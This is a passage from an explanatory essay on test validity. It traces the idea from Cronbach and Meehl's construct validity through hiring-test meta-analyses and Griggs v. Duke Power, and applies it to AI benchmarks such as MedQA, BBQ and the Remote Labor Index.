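Other critics object to averaging. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) calls the score a flat checklist. A system that can't store any new memories loses only ten points, and he doubts that such a system should be called generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that an average lets exceptional ability in one area make up for having none in another.

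Hendrycks and colleagues make a similar point. They warn that a system with a score of 90% and no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the ten separate scores along with the total. They also write that an engine's weakest components limit its horsepower, but in an average, high scores can make up for low ones. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, comes closer, but it would give GPT-5 zero because GPT-5 scored zero for storing memories. If GPT-5 had earned one of the ten points for storing memories, its geometric mean would be 49%.

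The three claims about g apply differently to this score. As a summary, it is less informative than g. Psychologists estimate how strongly each test reflects g from the correlations between tests, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues chose the weights themselves. People who do well on one kind of test also tend to do well on others, so an IQ gives some idea of how someone will do on each part of the test. But GPT-5's overall score of 57% doesn't show that it got full marks in mathematics and none for storing memories.

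It is also doubtful that the score measures a single property of the system. The studies of language models described earlier found strong general factors, so such a property may exist, but nobody used those factors to set the score's weights. The ten abilities come from research on how people differ, and the four human abilities that Ilić and Gignac tried did not fit models' scores.

Developers can retrain an AI system or give it a memory system, so nobody thinks its score is innate and fixed. People are more likely to misread GPT-5's score of 57% as meaning that it was more than halfway to AGI. Ten of its 43 missing points were for storing memories, and those could be much easier or harder to gain than the others. Of the 30 points gained between GPT-4 and GPT-5, a third came from processing images and sound, and none came from storing memories, so the overall rate of progress can't show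 when a system will earn those ten.

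## How construct validity entered the testing standards

Gould's question about g, whether a score reflects anything real in the person, applies to every test of something nobody can observe. In the 1940s psychologists usually avoided this question. They called a test valid for any criterion its scores correlated with, such as success in pilot training. In 1950 the American psychologist Anne Anastasi wrote that claiming a test measured anything more than its criterion was "pure speculation".

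This was good enough for choosing pilots, but after the Second World War personality tests spread through American hospitals and prisons, and nobody had an agreed criterion for anxiety or hidden hostility. The obvious substitute was a psychiatrist's opinion. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) uses an imaginary case to explain the problem with this. A psychologist wants to know whether patients who count the dots in a drawing are compulsively rigid, so he checks the test against a psychiatrist's ratings. One patient counted no dots, but the psychiatrist rated him rigid, partly because the patient had straightened a blotter on the desk. Straightening a blotter may be no better a sign of rigidity than counting dots, so the ratings can't show whether the test works.

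### The 1954 recommendations

In 1950 the American Psychological Association set up a committee to decide what publishers should find out about a test before selling it. Lee Cronbach chaired it, and Paul Meehl, a clinical psychologist, was a member. Its *Technical Recommendations* of 1954 distinguished four kinds of validity:

| Kind | What the tester has to show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive | Scores correlate with a criterion measured later | A block puzzle predicts who will do well in a factory |
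| Concurrent | Scores correlate with a criterion measured at about the same time | A multiple-choice spelling test replaces dictation |
| Content | The items are a fair sample of a defined set of tasks | A typing test samples the letters an office sends |
| Construct | Evidence and theory support reading the score as a measure of an attribute that has no adequate criterion | A questionnaire measures anxiety |

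The factory's managers don't care how well people handle blocks, but a counsellor needs to know whether a questionnaire measures anxiety, because she has to guess how a client will cope with situations where nobody has tried out the test.

An early draft of the committee's report criticised some tests by name, including the Study of Values, by Gordon Allport, a former president of the association. The test was meant to identify people who pursue truth, but its items mostly asked whether they approved of clear thinking and liked science, so someone with a theoretical interest in law or history could not show it. Allport complained to Cronbach, and the final report left the criticism out. Kindel's *Much Ado about Test Standards in Postwar US Psychology* treats their encounter as part of the origin of construct validity. A prison psychologist whose test the committee also criticised complained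 after publication but got no revision.

### Cronbach and Meehl's network

Cronbach and Meehl argued that to explain what a construct is, one has to state the laws in which it occurs. They called the whole set of laws a nomological network. A law can connect two constructs (anxiety makes people reason less well under threat), a construct and something observable (anxious people's palms sweat when they are threatened), or two observable things (people whose palms sweat over one exam also sweat over another). At least some of the laws must involve something observable, or nobody could ever find the theory wrong.

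Suppose that scores on a test, X, correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. Someone who only wants to predict sweating needs nothing else. But someone who claims that X measures proneness to anxiety has to deal with other explanations. Perhaps X measures academic ambition, since ambitious students would also be upset. Cronbach and Meehl imagined several more findings:

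| Correlation of X with | r | Expected if X measures anxiety? | Expected if X measures ambition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweating after failing the exam | 0.50 | Yes | Yes |
| Fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness | 0.45 | Yes | No |
| How far painful electric shocks disrupt thinking | 0.55 | Yes | No |
| An existing anxiety scale | 0.68 | Yes | No |
| Social class, career aims and values | about 0 | Yes | No |

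The first finding fits both explanations, so it doesn't help us choose between them. The near-zero correlations in the last row are as useful as the high ones above, because they make it fairly safe to reject ambition as an explanation.

Researchers can also gather evidence without correlations, such as by watching how people reach their answers. One researcher did this and found that a navy aptitude test required both spatial visualisation and mathematical reasoning. Researchers can also coach people. The test has some claim to measure intellectual ability if coaching improves schoolwork as well as test scores, but only a weak claim if it improves the scores alone.

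Cronbach and Meehl thought researchers could rarely express construct validity as one number, but could sometimes set limits on it. Suppose we define creativity as independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge. Then at least 16% of the test's reliable variance (0.40 squared) has nothing to do with creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory puzzle that calls for creativity, then probably at least 36% or so of the variance (0.60 squared) reflects creativity. That share would lie between 36% and 84%.

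A construct is most useful when it predicts things that no single criterion covers. Psychologists developed one scale of the MMPI, a long personality questionnaire, to identify hospital patients diagnosed as psychopathic. Other researchers later found raised scores among Minnesota hunters who had carelessly shot someone, pupils whose classmates thought them irresponsible, and Broadway actors. Cronbach and Meehl wrote that any clinician who knew the scale would have guessed these results. That is persuasive only if clinicians make their predictions beforehand, because a construct loose enough to cover both careless hunters and actors could be made to fit almost anyone.

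People can also come to trust a test more than the criterion first used to validate it. Psychologists first trusted Binet's scale because it tended to agree with teachers. By 1955, if a child had an IQ of 135 and three teachers called him stupid, Cronbach and Meehl would have looked for the explanation in his study habits or the teachers' judgement. People similarly came to trust thermometers over their own sense of warmth. Trusting the test over teachers is reasonable once it has predicted other things better than they can. Before that, doing so is too much like Brigham's defence of the Army's instructions, which no result could have contradicted.

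### When a prediction fails

Every prediction from a network depends on several assumptions, and any of them may be wrong. Imagine that people with high scores on X sweat no more than others before an electric shock:

| What may be wrong | In this example | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| The test | X measures only worry about exams | Write items about other threats and validate the new test |
| The theory | Anxious people sweat more over failure but not over pain | Divide anxiety into two kinds and test the new theory |
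| The experiment | The shock was so frightening that everyone's palms were soaked | Repeat it with a milder shock |

Cronbach and Meehl insisted on new data after any change to the test or theory, because the researcher has made the change to fit the old results. They warned that developers who always blame the theory for negative results are deluding themselves, unless they then look for a better theory. People who only want to use the test don't have to decide which explanation is right, but Cronbach and Meehl advised them to treat a sound negative study as a "stop sign" until someone has reconciled the test with the construct.

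### Campbell and Fiske's traits and methods

Two measures can also agree because they share a method. In 1920 the psychologist Edward Thorndike noticed that ratings of teachers' intelligence correlated at 0.63 with ratings of their voices. He thought this was unreasonably high, and took it as a sign that a general impression of each teacher had influenced both ratings.

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed measuring at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and comparing all the correlations. One of their examples covers 166 people, whose intelligence and effort researchers measured through both peer ratings and objective measures:

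| | Rated intelligence | Rated effort | Objective intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated effort | 0.66 | | |
| Objective intelligence | 0.46 | 0.29 | |
| Objective effort | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

Convergent validity requires different measures of the same trait to agree. Here the peer ratings agree moderately with the objective measures, correlating 0.46 for intelligence and 0.40 for effort. Discriminant validity requires these correlations to be higher than those between different traits. The ratings fail this test because rated intelligence also correlates 0.46 with objective effort. The two ratings correlate 0.66 with each other, although the objective measures of the same traits correlate only 0.10, so the peers seem to have reported one general impression twice. A researcher who saw only the correlation between rated and objective intelligence would have thought the peers were fairly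 good judges of intelligence.

Campbell and Fiske admitted that their examples gave "a rather sorry picture", in which methods usually influenced scores more than traits did. A test of "social intelligence" did especially badly, showing no sign of measuring a separate ability. Its memory, comprehension and vocabulary parts correlated only 0.23 to 0.31 with one another, but 0.31 to 0.48 with the corresponding parts of a test of ordinary mental alertness.

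### Messick and the current Standards

In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, the psychologist Samuel Messick called the division of validity into separate kinds fragmented and incomplete. He regarded predictions, content and correlations with other tests as different evidence for one judgement about what a score means. Cronbach eventually agreed. Messick also counted the social consequences of using a test as part of its validity. This is harder to accept, because a thermometer is no less accurate when a landlord uses it to justify turning off the heating. But bad consequences can be a clue that something is wrong with the measurement. A science test that keeps able immigrants out of a course, for example, may be measuring their English.

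The 2014 edition of AERA, APA and NCME's *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the successor to the 1954 recommendations, follows Messick in treating validity as a single concept. It defines validity as a property of an interpretation of scores for a particular use, and rejects the phrase "the validity of the test". For example, evidence that a mathematics test places pupils in the right course doesn't show that a school can use the test to evaluate teachers. Anyone who uses a test for a new purpose has to supply the evidence for that use. By this rule, Brigham rather than the Army was responsible for showing that the Army tests could rank nations.

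A test can measure a construct poorly because it leaves out part of it, as an anxiety test does if it covers only physical symptoms, or because it also measures something else, as a mathematics test does if weak readers can't follow the questions. Testers can look for both problems by examining the test's content, how people reach their answers, the correlations between items, the test's relations with other measures, and the consequences of using it.

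The three organisations are revising the document again, and AERA's *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards* (2024) lists the people responsible. Zahner, Steedle and colleagues report in *Results from NCME Survey on Revisions to the Standards* that respondents wanted the new edition to cover AI and machine learning.

### Borsboom's objection

In 2004 Denny Borsboom and colleagues proposed a much simpler definition of validity. As summarised in *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027), a measure is valid only if the attribute it is meant to measure exists in whatever is being tested and changes in that attribute cause changes in the score.

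The two approaches can lead to different conclusions about the same test. If Thomson was right that there is no general ability, a test meant to measure it could still predict grades and correlate with other tests as Spearman's theory requires. A researcher using Cronbach and Meehl's network might therefore accept the test as valid. It would be invalid by Borsboom's definition, because there would be no general ability to cause the scores.

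Borsboom's definition clarifies what the argument is about but doesn't make the answer easier to find. Researchers would still need the kinds of evidence that Cronbach and Meehl described, preferably from experiments that change the attribute. A college would still have to decide whether to use a test that predicts grades for unknown reasons.

In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack complains that few researchers follow Cronbach and Meehl's recommendations, and that the construct validity of many popular measures is therefore unknown. This may be partly because the programme needs theories precise enough to be proved wrong, and Cronbach and Meehl themselves described psychology's formulations as "crude, half-explicit".

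### What benchmark builders report

Bean and colleagues found a similar gap in AI research. They began with 46,114 conference papers, narrowed them down with keywords and a language model, and had experts read the remaining papers. Of the 445 benchmarks they reviewed, 78% came with a definition of what they were meant to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. About 53% came with some evidence of construct validity, though Bean and colleagues counted even a builder's suggestion that the design better captured what users wanted as evidence. These percentages are rough, because reviewers who read the same papers agreed only moderately.

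Their eight recommendations begin with defining the phenomenon being measured, including what the benchmark leaves out, and measuring any components separately. Builders should also check whether unrelated skills affect the score. If a reasoning benchmark requires background knowledge, evaluators should first test the model on that knowledge and adjust the score. If it requires a strict output format, they should allow retries to distinguish formatting errors from failures at the task. Builders who reuse an old dataset should compare results on the new version with those on the original.

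In 2025 Olawale Salaudeen and colleagues proposed a framework that starts from the claim someone wants to make. A high score on a mathematics benchmark may be enough to show that a model can solve that kind of exam question, but showing that it can reason in general takes more evidence. Reviewers of research papers could require such evidence. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) asks reviewers to expect a detailed discussion of each benchmark's construct validity, and warns that a benchmark's popularity is not evidence of its validity.

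Desai and colleagues adapted Campbell and Fiske's method to 56 benchmarks. They grouped the benchmarks by what their builders said they measured, ranked 53 models on each one and compared the rankings. Benchmarks for the same safety concept, such as bias, often agreed only weakly. Benchmarks for different capabilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, often agreed as strongly as two benchmarks for the same capability. Sometimes benchmarks with a common design feature, such as the scoring format, agreed more than benchmarks for the same concept.

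The result for capabilities doesn't show that reasoning and knowledge are the same, because a strong general factor would produce the same pattern. The result for BBQ, a bias benchmark, matters more in practice. Models' accuracy on BBQ followed their rankings on reasoning benchmarks more closely than their rankings on other bias benchmarks. BBQ is often the only bias benchmark companies report results for when they release a model, so a company could present an improvement in reasoning as a reduction in bias.

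Small changes in method can affect results too. Lin describes a study of GPT models' moral choices in which relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' apparent preferences. If the models had stable moral preferences, changing the labels should have made no difference.

### A medical benchmark checked against patient records

Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, compared the MedQA benchmark with the work it is supposed to represent. MedQA consists of multiple-choice questions from the American medical licensing exam, and researchers often take a high score as a sign that a model has medical knowledge. Alaa and colleagues matched each question with ten real patients from a large hospital whose doctors had recorded the same drug or diagnosis in their plans.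 They then tested seven models, all now old, on both the questions and the patient cases.

The last column below is calculated from the others, assuming that the overall accuracy covers the same matched patients:

| Model | MedQA | Patient cases | Cases where it got the MedQA question right | Cases where it got the question wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% | 9% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% | 26% |
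| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% | 18% |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% | 40% |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 49% | 19% |
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% | 39% |
| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% | 11% |

Alaa and colleagues saw little improvement from the third column to the fourth and concluded that a correct answer on MedQA does not strongly predict success with similar patients. But the third column already includes the cases in the fourth. Comparing right answers with wrong ones gives a larger difference for most of the models, such as 45% against 9% for PMY MedLlama. A correct answer is therefore some evidence that the model can handle that drug or diagnosis in practice.

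MedQA did much worse at ranking the models. Across the seven, accuracy on MedQA and accuracy on patient cases had a correlation of −0.06. With so few models, the true correlation could still be strongly positive or strongly negative.

Cronbach and Meehl's three explanations all apply to this failure:

- **The test:** MedQA supplies a list of possible answers, which real patients don't, and the models' accuracy fell as the list got longer. It also asks too much about diagnosis and too little about treatment.
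- **The theory:** Medical knowledge may not be enough to find the relevant facts in a cluttered patient record. In that case MedQA could be a good measure of knowledge and still a poor guide to clinical work.
- **The experiment:** GPT-4 often gave no answer at all on the real notes. Two patients with the same diagnosis may also need very different reasoning, so the matching may have been too crude.

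To tell these explanations apart, an evaluator can rerun the same models after removing the answer options from MedQA, then after removing the irrelevant details from the patient notes, and then with a prompt that requires an answer. If the rankings agree once the irrelevant details are gone, those details probably caused the disagreement. If they agree once GPT-4 has to answer, the experiment itself was at fault.

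Alaa and colleagues suggest that hospitals run such checks on their own records and publish only the results, so that no patient data leaves the hospital. Researchers could then rank benchmarks by how well they predict models' performance in hospitals. Until then, a hospital choosing a model would do better to test the candidates on its own cases than to pick the one with the highest MedQA score.

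## Cognitive tests that predict without an agreed theory

Psychologists had tested well over a million people before they tried to agree on what the tests measured. In 1921 the *Journal of Educational Psychology* published the views of leading researchers (fourteen, by EBSCO's count) on what intelligence is. Terman equated it with abstract thinking, others stressed the ability to learn or to adapt, and some included perseverance. When Robert Sternberg and Douglas Detterman repeated the exercise in 1986, two dozen experts gave two dozen somewhat different definitions, according to Neisser and colleagues.

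Thorndike, a contributor to *Intelligence and Its Measurement* (1921), thought prediction mattered more than the definition of intelligence. He wrote that a score's value lies in "prophesying how well a person will do in other intellectual tasks". He expected a 12-year-old's score to predict success in book-learning rather accurately, in work with machines, crops or merchandise less accurately, and in dealings with people perhaps less accurately still. He advised testers to claim no more than they had demonstrated, and feared that some, himself included, had already claimed too much.

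Two years later Boring wrote in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* that "intelligence is what the tests test". Sternberg and Kaufman, in *Human Abilities*, call this definition empty and circular, and Terman (1921), in *Intelligence and Its Measurement*, had already warned against defining intelligence by success on a particular scale. But Boring offered it only as a starting point, which researchers could extend by correlating test scores with other things. He then misread correlations, thinking that an ability that correlated 60% with intelligence was about 60% intelligence and 40% something else. The shared part is the square of the correlation, or 36%.

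### School grades

Thorndike was right about book-learning. The 1996 task force reported that test scores correlate at about 0.50 with school grades and 0.55 with years of education. Later research on more than 105,000 people found a correlation of 0.54 with grades, after correcting for noise and range restriction.

In 2009 Arthur Poropat reported average uncorrected correlations of 0.58 for primary school, 0.24 for secondary school and 0.23 for higher education. Almost all of the drop happens by secondary school, so selection by universities, which narrows the range of ability, can't explain it. Older pupils take different subjects from one another, and their grades may depend more on how hard they work. The primary school figure comes from only four samples, so the real drop may be smaller.

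### Why the estimate for job performance fell

For decades, personnel psychologists thought that ability tests predicted job performance about as well as they predicted grades. *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998) reported a correlation of 0.51 between ability tests and job performance. *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) re-examined the evidence and concluded that the field had overestimated how well most hiring methods predict job performance. It put the correlation for ability tests at 0.31.

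The 0.51 came from an analysis that John Hunter had made in 1983 of studies by the US Employment Service. The studies compared workers' scores on its General Aptitude Test Battery with their supervisors' ratings. For jobs of medium complexity, Hunter reached his figure in two steps:

| Stage | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Average correlation found in the studies | 0.28 |
| After correcting for unreliable ratings: 0.28 / √0.60 | 0.36 |
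| After correcting for range restriction | 0.51 |

The first correction is needed because two supervisors often disagree about the same worker. The dispute is mainly about the second correction, which is for range restriction. It is warranted when the workers in a study differ less in their test scores than the applicants did and the researcher has a sound estimate of how much less.

If a company hires the top half of its applicants on the test alone, the scores of those it hires have only 60% of the applicants' spread, so the correction should be large. But in about 80% of the Employment Service studies, researchers tested people who already had the job. In the others, employers never saw the applicants' scores. The employers must have chosen these workers in some other way, such as by interview. An interview narrows the range of test scores only to the extent that the two are correlated:

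spread left in test scores = √(1 − r² × (1 − s²))

Here r is the correlation between the test and the interview, and s is the share of the spread left in interview scores. Sackett and colleagues found that different hiring methods rarely correlate above 0.5. If r is 0.5 and a company hires the half of applicants with the highest interview scores, s is 0.6 and the test scores keep 92% of their spread. Even if everyone hired had the same interview score, the test scores would keep 87%.

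Hunter had put the figure at 67%. He had no scores for the applicants to each job, so he used the spread of scores among workers pooled from all the jobs. The pool included people who would never apply for the same job, which probably made it too varied.

Other researchers had made a related mistake. They could measure range restriction in only a few studies, often ones where the employer had used the test to hire, and they then applied the same correction to all the others. One European review had data on range restriction for only 20 of its 120 studies, and part of that data was inferred from hiring rates. The two corrections raised its average correlation from 0.29 to 0.62, although 78% of its studies tested current employees.

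Sackett and colleagues had no estimate of range restriction that they trusted, so they made no correction for it. Removing that correction alone lowers Hunter's estimate from 0.51 to 0.36. The further drop to 0.31 came from including jobs of every complexity and adding newer American studies and two European reviews. They accepted that their estimate might be slightly too low, and preferred this to one that was probably much too high.

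### The replies

*To correct or not to correct for range restriction* (Oh, Mendoza and Le, 2023) objected that a lack of information about range restriction doesn't show that there was none. It proposed estimating the spread of applicants' scores from national norms, reduced by about 10% because applicants for any one job are more alike than the whole workforce. It also cited a 1984 review in which tests predicted about equally well in studies of current employees and in studies that followed people over time.

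*A reply to commentaries on “Revisiting the design of selection systems”* defended the lower estimate and pointed out that the 1984 review had distinguished three kinds of study. The average correlation was 0.34 for current employees, 0.30 for people followed over time whose employers had not used the test, and 0.26 where employers had used it to hire. We would expect the low figure in the last group if hiring on a test narrows the range of scores.

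They also tried Hunter's method on newer Employment Service data from about 38,000 people. After the 10% reduction, the applicants' estimated spread was only 6% larger than the workers', compared with 50% in Hunter's analysis. But when they applied the same reduction to another team's reanalysis of the older studies, the applicants' spread was about 16% larger. Correcting Hunter's 0.36 for that difference gives roughly 0.41. His 0.51 therefore looks too high, and 0.31 may be somewhat too low for the period it covers.

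The relation may also have weakened since then. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) covers 153 samples from this century, with 40,740 people. The average correlation was 0.16 before corrections and 0.22 after. Critics suspected that many of these studies were designed to make newer hiring methods look good, but the researchers' preliminary check found no sign of this.

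Supervisors' ratings may be the larger problem. *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring* (Cucina and Hayes, 2023) cites US Army research in which ability correlated only 0.15 with ratings by supervisors and peers, but 0.65 with measured proficiency at soldiering. One explanation is that a soldier will try hard to repair a radio when he knows an examiner is watching, whereas ratings also reflect his effort on an ordinary day, and an employer may care about either his proficiency or his everyday effort.

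*It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability* adds the objection that a single average ignores how complex the job is. Six of the critics have since published a joint defence of the tests, *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, 2025).

### What the estimates mean for an employer

Suppose an employer hires the fifth of applicants with the highest test scores, and that scores and performance both follow a bell curve. A good hire is someone who performs better than the average applicant would have, and a bad hire is someone who would rank in the bottom fifth:

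| | r = 0 | r = 0.22 | r = 0.31 | r = 0.51 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good hires out of 100 | 50 | 62 | 67 | 79 |
| Bad hires out of 100 | 20 | 12 | 9 | 4 |
| Good hires out of 100 if the employer takes the top half instead | 50 | 57 | 60 | 67 |

With the estimate lowered from 0.51 to 0.31, an employer can expect 12 fewer good hires in every 100. The test is still much better than choosing at random, at least for an employer who can turn most applicants away.

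The lower figure matters more when the employer has other methods to choose from. In a 2023 article, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues calculated how well six common methods together would predict performance, with and without the ability test. Dropping the test reduced the combined correlation from 0.66 to 0.46 on the old estimates, but only from 0.61 to 0.56 on the new ones.

Structured interviews, in which every applicant gets the same job-related questions, had the highest average, 0.42. But the middle 80% of estimates ranged from 0.18 to 0.66, so an employer can't assume its own interviews will do as well as the average.

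### Whether prediction is enough

A company with 500 applicants for 100 similar jobs can benefit from a test without knowing why it works, just as doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. A theory also doesn't guarantee a good test. Galton had a clear theory of why sharp senses should go with intelligence, but his tests were of little use for judging individuals. Binet's test helped schools even though he had much less theory.

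Predicting without an agreed theory becomes a problem when conditions change. Sackett and colleagues suggest that the correlation fell in this century because factory work gave way to jobs that depend more on teamwork. Some of their critics argue that modern jobs require more learning and handling of information, so ability should matter more than before. Both arguments sound reasonable, but in 1998 nobody had a theory precise enough to predict which effect would be stronger, and an employer who relied on the figure of 0.51 had no warning that it might not last.

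An employer also can't tell from a correlation how to improve anyone's work. If a company drills its clerks on number series until their scores go up, they may only have become better at number series. They will do their jobs better only if the drill has also changed whatever made high scorers good clerks.

A correlation also doesn't show whom the test will misjudge. Neisser and colleagues describe Brazilian street children who had failed mathematics at school but could do all the arithmetic they needed for their street businesses. An employer who used a written arithmetic test to hire market traders would have turned these children away, and would probably never have discovered the mistake, because employers see only how well the people they hire perform.

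Thorndike's advice still seems right. Prediction is enough for an employer who uses the same test for the same job with similar applicants and keeps checking the results, but not for someone who wants to use the test for a new job or tell a child what they will never be able to do.

### Benchmarks and paid work

AI evaluators have no well-established equivalent of the 0.31. To get one, they would need to measure how useful many different models are at work and compare this with the models' benchmark scores.

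The Remote Labor Index comes close to measuring job performance directly. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025 with 240 projects that freelancers had completed, including animations, architectural designs and data analyses. An AI agent gets the same brief and files the freelancer got. Human evaluators then decide whether a reasonable client would find the agent's work at least as good as the freelancer's.

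The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, or six of them. By then the best models answered about 90% of questions correctly on AIME, the school mathematics competition. A high score on short, well-defined problems was evidently a poor predictor of whether a model could finish a project that might take a freelancer days.

Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3% of paid projects, while its own Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each succeeded on about 21%. Benchmark scores had also risen over that time, so they do rise with success on paid projects when the models are far apart. They are less useful for choosing between leading models. In September, Astra had been two points ahead of Fable 5.1 on Epoch AI's index, which suggests they were about equally capable. Fable 5.2 is a newer version, which may explain part of its lead on paid projects,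 but few buyers would have guessed from the index that it would succeed about twice as often as Astra.

Personnel psychologists distinguish signs from samples. An ability test is a sign, because it measures something that ought to help with the job, while a sample has the applicant do part of the job. In Sackett and colleagues' revised ranking, most of the best methods are close to samples, such as work tests and interviews about the job. The Remote Labor Index is a sample of freelance work, so it should be a better guide to such work than a mathematics benchmark is. It is a weaker guide to jobs where people have to keep checking what a client wants or work with colleagues for months.

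### Trials with people using AI

A model can do well alone and still be of little help to the person using it. METR tested this in early 2025 with 16 experienced software developers, who worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

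The developers had expected AI to make them 24% faster. Tasks took them 19% longer when they could use it, yet afterwards they believed it had made them 20% faster. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had solved more than 60% of the problems on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark made from real software bugs, but that score did not predict well how much time it would save these developers. They had knowledge of their code that the model lacked, and they spent time checking and correcting its output. Someone new to the project might have gained more.

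METR began a larger trial later in 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Developers who had taken part in the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took about 4% less. Both margins of error included no effect. METR thought the true speed-up was probably larger, because some developers refused to join a study that required them to do half their tasks without AI, and others withheld tasks they didn't want to do without it. The tasks on which AI helped most were therefore the most likely to be missing. This selection effect distorts the result much as hiring on a test distorts the test's correlation with performance.

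Benchmarks can also count work as successful when its users would reject it. METR asked open-source software maintainers to review AI-written fixes that had passed SWE-bench's automatic tests, and they would have rejected about half. A supervisor's rating is a flawed measure of job performance, but it at least comes from someone who depends on the work.

Medicine provides a similar example. In a 2025 trial by Andrew Bean and colleagues, about 1,300 British adults read descriptions of medical problems and decided what might be wrong and what to do. Working alone, the language models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People who used the same models did so in fewer than 35%, no better than a control group who could use any sources they liked. Some of the people using the models left out important details when they described the problem. Newer models may ask better questions,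 but a benchmark that gives the model the whole case at once can't show whether they do.

None of these trials gives a correlation across many models, and Alaa and colleagues' comparison of MedQA with patient cases covered only seven models. A company choosing a model can still get better evidence than an employer choosing a person, because the employer never sees how rejected applicants would have done the job. The company can give every candidate model the same 50 past projects and have its staff judge the results without knowing which model produced each one.

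## Griggs v. Duke Power and the job-relatedness of employment tests

Until 1971, American employers could usually require applicants to pass a test without showing that it was related to the job. The Supreme Court restricted this practice in Griggs v. Duke Power, a case about a power station in North Carolina.

### The Dan River plant

Duke Power's Dan River station had 95 employees, 14 of them Black. The company employed Black workers only in its Labor department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in any other department. In 1955 it began requiring a high school diploma for most of the better jobs. On 2 July 1965, the day Title VII of the Civil Rights Act made racial discrimination in employment illegal, the company added two tests for new employees seeking work outside Labor. It also opened the other departments to Black workers, but only if they had a diploma or,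 from that September, passed both tests.

The Wonderlic test has 50 questions and a 12-minute time limit, and is meant to measure general intelligence. The Bennett test uses pictures of pulleys, gears and other devices to measure mechanical understanding. Duke Power set both pass marks near the median for high school graduates, so about half of graduates would pass each test. If scores on the two tests had a correlation of 0.5, about a third of graduates would pass both.

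In the 1960 census, 34% of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. In another case, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, had found that 58% of white people and 6% of Black people passed a set of tests that included the two Duke Power used.

Thirteen of the Black workers, including Willie Griggs, sued. The lower courts found that Duke Power had not intended to discriminate. A company executive testified that the requirements were expected to improve the general quality of the workforce, but nobody had studied whether they did. The U.S. Supreme Court said in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971) that neither requirement was intended to measure the ability to learn a particular job. Some of the best evidence against the diploma rule was that white workers hired without diplomas before 1955 were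 still doing well and winning promotions.

The court ruled unanimously for the workers. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that tests are obviously useful, but that an employer's tests must "measure the person for the job and not the person in the abstract". The court decided that when a test excludes one group much more often than another, the employer has to find out whether it predicts performance in the job. The ruling did not establish that the Wonderlic was useless at a power station. Ability tests predict performance to some extent in most jobs, and the Wonderlic might have done so at Dan River.

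### Who has to prove what

A company's first attempt to supply such evidence went badly. The North Carolina paper mill in *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975) used the Wonderlic and a revised version of the Army's Beta test. Four months before the trial, it hired a psychologist, who spent half a day at the plant and designed a study. Mill officials compared the test scores of 105 workers, in ten groups of jobs, with how supervisors ranked those workers. Scores and rankings were significantly related in some groups but not in others.

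The Supreme Court rejected the study. Supervisors had ranked the workers without clear standards. Most of the jobs studied were near the top of the promotion ladder, but the mill used the tests to hire people at the bottom. The workers studied were also experienced and nearly all white, unlike many applicants.

These are good objections, but the court also held the inconsistent results against the mill, and one would expect those from small groups. The ten groups averaged about ten people each. With ten people, a true correlation of 0.28, the average in Hunter's Employment Service studies before corrections, would reach statistical significance only about one time in ten. The tests could have worked equally well in every group and still produced significant results in only some of them.

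Lawyers call this kind of claim disparate impact, because it concerns a practice's unequal effect and not the employer's motives. A case now has three steps:

1. The workers identify a particular practice, such as a test with a pass mark, and show that it causes unequal results by race, sex, religion or national origin.
2. The employer must then prove that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
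3. If the employer succeeds, the workers can still win by showing that it refused to adopt an equally effective alternative with a less unequal effect.

In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), about an Alaskan salmon cannery, the Supreme Court made the second step easier for employers, who only had to produce some evidence of a business reason. The workers then had to persuade the judge that the reason was inadequate. Congress put the burden of proof back on employers in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, but kept the requirement that workers identify a specific practice.

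The 1991 Act also banned employers from adjusting test scores by race. In the 1980s the US Employment Service had reported applicants' scores as percentiles within their own racial group, so a Black and a white applicant with the same percentile could have quite different raw scores. This reduced the test's unequal effect by changing the norm group.

### The Uniform Guidelines

In 1978 four federal agencies issued the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, which describe three ways to validate a test. They correspond closely to the psychologists' categories of 1954. The number of "essential" items of documentation for each comes from the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026):

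| Route | What the employer has to show | Example for a typist | Essential items |
|---|---|---|---|
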